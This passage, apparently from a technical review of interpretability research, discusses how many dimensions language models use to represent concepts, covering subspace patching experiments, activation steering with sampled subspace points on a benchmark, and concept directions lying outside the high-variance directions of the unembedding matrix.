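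Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, applied the idea to a subspace found by centroid PCA. They studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, which requires it to track the number of characters in the current line. They computed a centroid for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six components captured 95% of the variance among the centroids. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, replacing the average activation for 42 with the average for another count, only within those six dimensions, was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Removing the leading components, unlike removing random directions, had a large effect mainly where the next token should be a line break.

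This is much better causal evidence than TriForm's overlap, because the output had to change in a particular way. It also favours the low-dimensional view, since 150 centroids could have spanned 149 dimensions. However, the swap used a single prompt, and success with six dimensions does not show that the others have no effect. The same experiments show how a score can flatten too early. A linear regression predicting the count from a single direction explained 98.5% of the count's variance, but the centroids lie on a curve that twists through all six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this curvature helps the model tell nearby counts apart without using a separate dimension for each.

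*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) varies how many dimensions are swapped. Each text describes alternative situations, or mental spaces, and the swap should make the model answer with the value from the other situation. In Qwen2.5-3B, swapping a learned subspace of one or two dimensions changed at least 90% of the answers, and two to four dimensions changed all of them. Random directions were an unreliable control, since three draws at the same layer changed between 2% and 57% of the answers. The success rate can't exceed 100%, so its plateau at four dimensions doesn't show that the model uses only four.

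Another problem is that patching a learned subspace can move the output further than a full replacement would. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a single direction to change the sentiment of a movie review's continuation in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching it moved the output about three times as far as replacing the entire input. This can happen, for example, when the difference between source and target is (1, 0) and the gradient is (1, 1). Patching the whole activation then has an effect of 1, but patching only along the direction halfway between those two vectors has an effect of 1.207. The perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207, which whole-activation patching includes and the learned patch leaves out.

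Training that rewards a larger effect will tend to find such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that if all the swaps also share one gradient direction, the largest possible effect is, to first order, the same for every k below the full dimension. A sweep with learned subspaces could then be flat from k = 1, whatever the dimension of the concept. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing the effect of every learned subspace with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place. Centroid PCA does not use the output to choose its directions, so this selection effect does not apply to the subspaces in TriForm or the line-breaking study.

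Patching can show an effect for dimensions that don't affect the output in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives an example with the output h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄. If h₁ and h₂ are always equal in normal use, they cancel, but replacing h₁ alone with its value from another input changes the output. The paper describes such exact cancellation as unlikely in practical models. A patch can also activate a pathway that is otherwise dormant. Because of this problem, Makelov and colleagues recommend patching in the residual stream, the running activation that passes from layer to layer, according to *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025). The TriForm and line-breaking experiments both patch there.

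A researcher could test the dimensions past TriForm's plateau by patching in components 1 to 10 from a different kind of reasoning, then 11 to 17, then all 17. They could measure the effect as the change in the difference between the log probabilities of the two possible answers, as *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* does for its own subspaces. If the later components don't affect the output, patching them alone should have no more effect than an equally large change in random directions. For small changes, the effects of patching the two sets separately should also add up to the effect of patching all 17.

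### Steering with samples from a subspace

Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, compared subspaces of different sizes by using them to steer what models write. Their benchmark covers six concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years) and four models. For each value of a concept, such as "lion", GPT-5 wrote sentences that end with the word, and the researchers recorded the activation just before it. They used several methods to find a subspace, with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 dimensions, then drew random points from it:

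s = b + Lz.

The columns of L are the basis of the subspace, z is a list of k random numbers, and b is the offset, which sets where the subspace is centred. For most of the subspaces, b is the mean activation for the concept. The researchers then moved the model's activation h towards each point while it answered an unrelated prompt:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αs.

The strength α decreased over the course of the answer to keep the model fluent. Another language model rated whether the answer mentioned the concept, read fluently and followed the instruction. A fourth measure, diversity, rewarded samples that led to many different animals or countries. Each measure ranges from 0 to 2, and the final score is their harmonic mean, so one low value lowers it sharply. The table gives the average over the six concepts. The third row uses SVD on the differences between centroids, which finds the same directions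 as centroid PCA.

| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.75 |
| Single difference in means, no offset | 1.04 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| Subspace of centroid differences, with offset | 1.59 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.45 |
| Random points in all directions around the mean | 1.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

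The subspaces beat the single directions in all four models, although asking the model for the concept worked even better in the three larger ones. But the single directions also lack the offset b, so this comparison changes both dimension and offset. To separate the two, Appapogu and colleagues set b to zero for the subspaces, which lowered the subspaces' scores in every model. With the offset in place, scores changed little between 1 and 16 dimensions, apart from slight gains for some concepts.

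In Gemma-3-1B, the offset mattered more than the basis. Points scattered in every direction around the mean scored 1.39, close to the subspace's 1.59. The same method failed in the other models, often because the text broke down. In Llama-3.1-8B, fluency was 0.64, compared with 1.79 for the subspace. The size of the change may explain some of these failures. With the same spread per dimension, a random point in 4,096 dimensions lies on average 16 times as far from the mean as one in 16 dimensions, and the researchers had to choose the spread by trial.

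The small effect of k is another plateau, but it doesn't mean that one dimension is enough to represent animals. The offset moves every sample towards animals in general, which can raise the concept score without any information about how a lion differs from a frog. Sweeps with RSA or centred CKA measure only those differences, so the offset, which contributed most to steering in Gemma-3-1B, doesn't affect the scores that plateau in TriForm. Diversity is more relevant to the number of dimensions, but it makes up only a quarter of the final score, and differences between prompts can also lead a model to name different animals.

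For days of the week, the shape within the subspace also mattered. In Gemma-3-27B, sampling from a closed curve through the seven centroids scored 1.93, compared with 1.84 for the best flat subspace. In Llama-3.1-8B, the curve scored lower than the subspace, at 1.71 compared with 1.81. Appapogu and colleagues tested only one layer per model and relied on language models' ratings, which sometimes differ from people's.

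### Concepts outside the high-variance directions

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, found that concept directions tend to lie away from the highest-variance directions of the unembedding matrix, which holds the vector a model uses to score each possible next token. In 17 models, they compared the matrix's principal directions, ranked by variance, with 27 concept vectors, such as the average difference between male and female words.

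A random vector has about half its squared length in the first half of the directions, which hold 76% of the variance on average. The concept vectors reached half their squared length only after directions that together hold 93% of the variance. This gap was clear in 14 of the models, absent in two Llama 3.2 models and reversed in OLMoE-1B-7B. Subtracting two activations cancels whatever they share, which alone could produce the pattern. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis in some of the models using classifiers and sparse autoencoder features, whose directions are learned without subtracting pairs, and found the same pattern.

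These low-variance directions are different from the late components of a concept sweep, because a direction can rank high in centroid PCA even if the unembedding vectors vary little along it. The result is evidence against ordering a sweep by overall variance, but it doesn't show that components 11 to 17 in TriForm are important.

Acharya and colleagues also split each concept vector into parts, including one in the top tenth of the directions and one in the bottom tenth, and steered with each part separately. They scaled each part by a factor called the strength, added it at four layers, and measured how much perplexity rose on ten Wikipedia passages. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts text less well.

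| Model | Strength | Rise with high-variance part | Rise with low-variance part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 383% | 223% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 11% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 18,000% | 59,000% |

The high-variance part did significantly more damage in the first three models, but the difference was not significant in the last two at these strengths. Acharya and colleagues chose the strengths after seeing all the results, and the part that did more damage varied. At a strength of 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose by an average of 230% for the high-variance part and 90,000% for the low-variance part. The experiment is weak evidence that concepts are safer to steer through low-variance directions. It does show that those directions can strongly affect the output, but perplexity measures damage to the text, not whether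 the model expresses the concept.

A test on parts of speech gives clearer evidence that variance is a poor guide to information. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top tenth of the directions holds 27.5% of the unembedding variance and the bottom tenth only 1.8%. A classifier identified a word's part of speech with 64.1% accuracy from the top tenth and 62.5% from the bottom tenth, compared with 60.2% from random subspaces of the same size. Accuracy was higher from the top tenth in six of the eight models tested on English and higher from the bottom tenth in the other two, but the difference was never more than about five percentage points.
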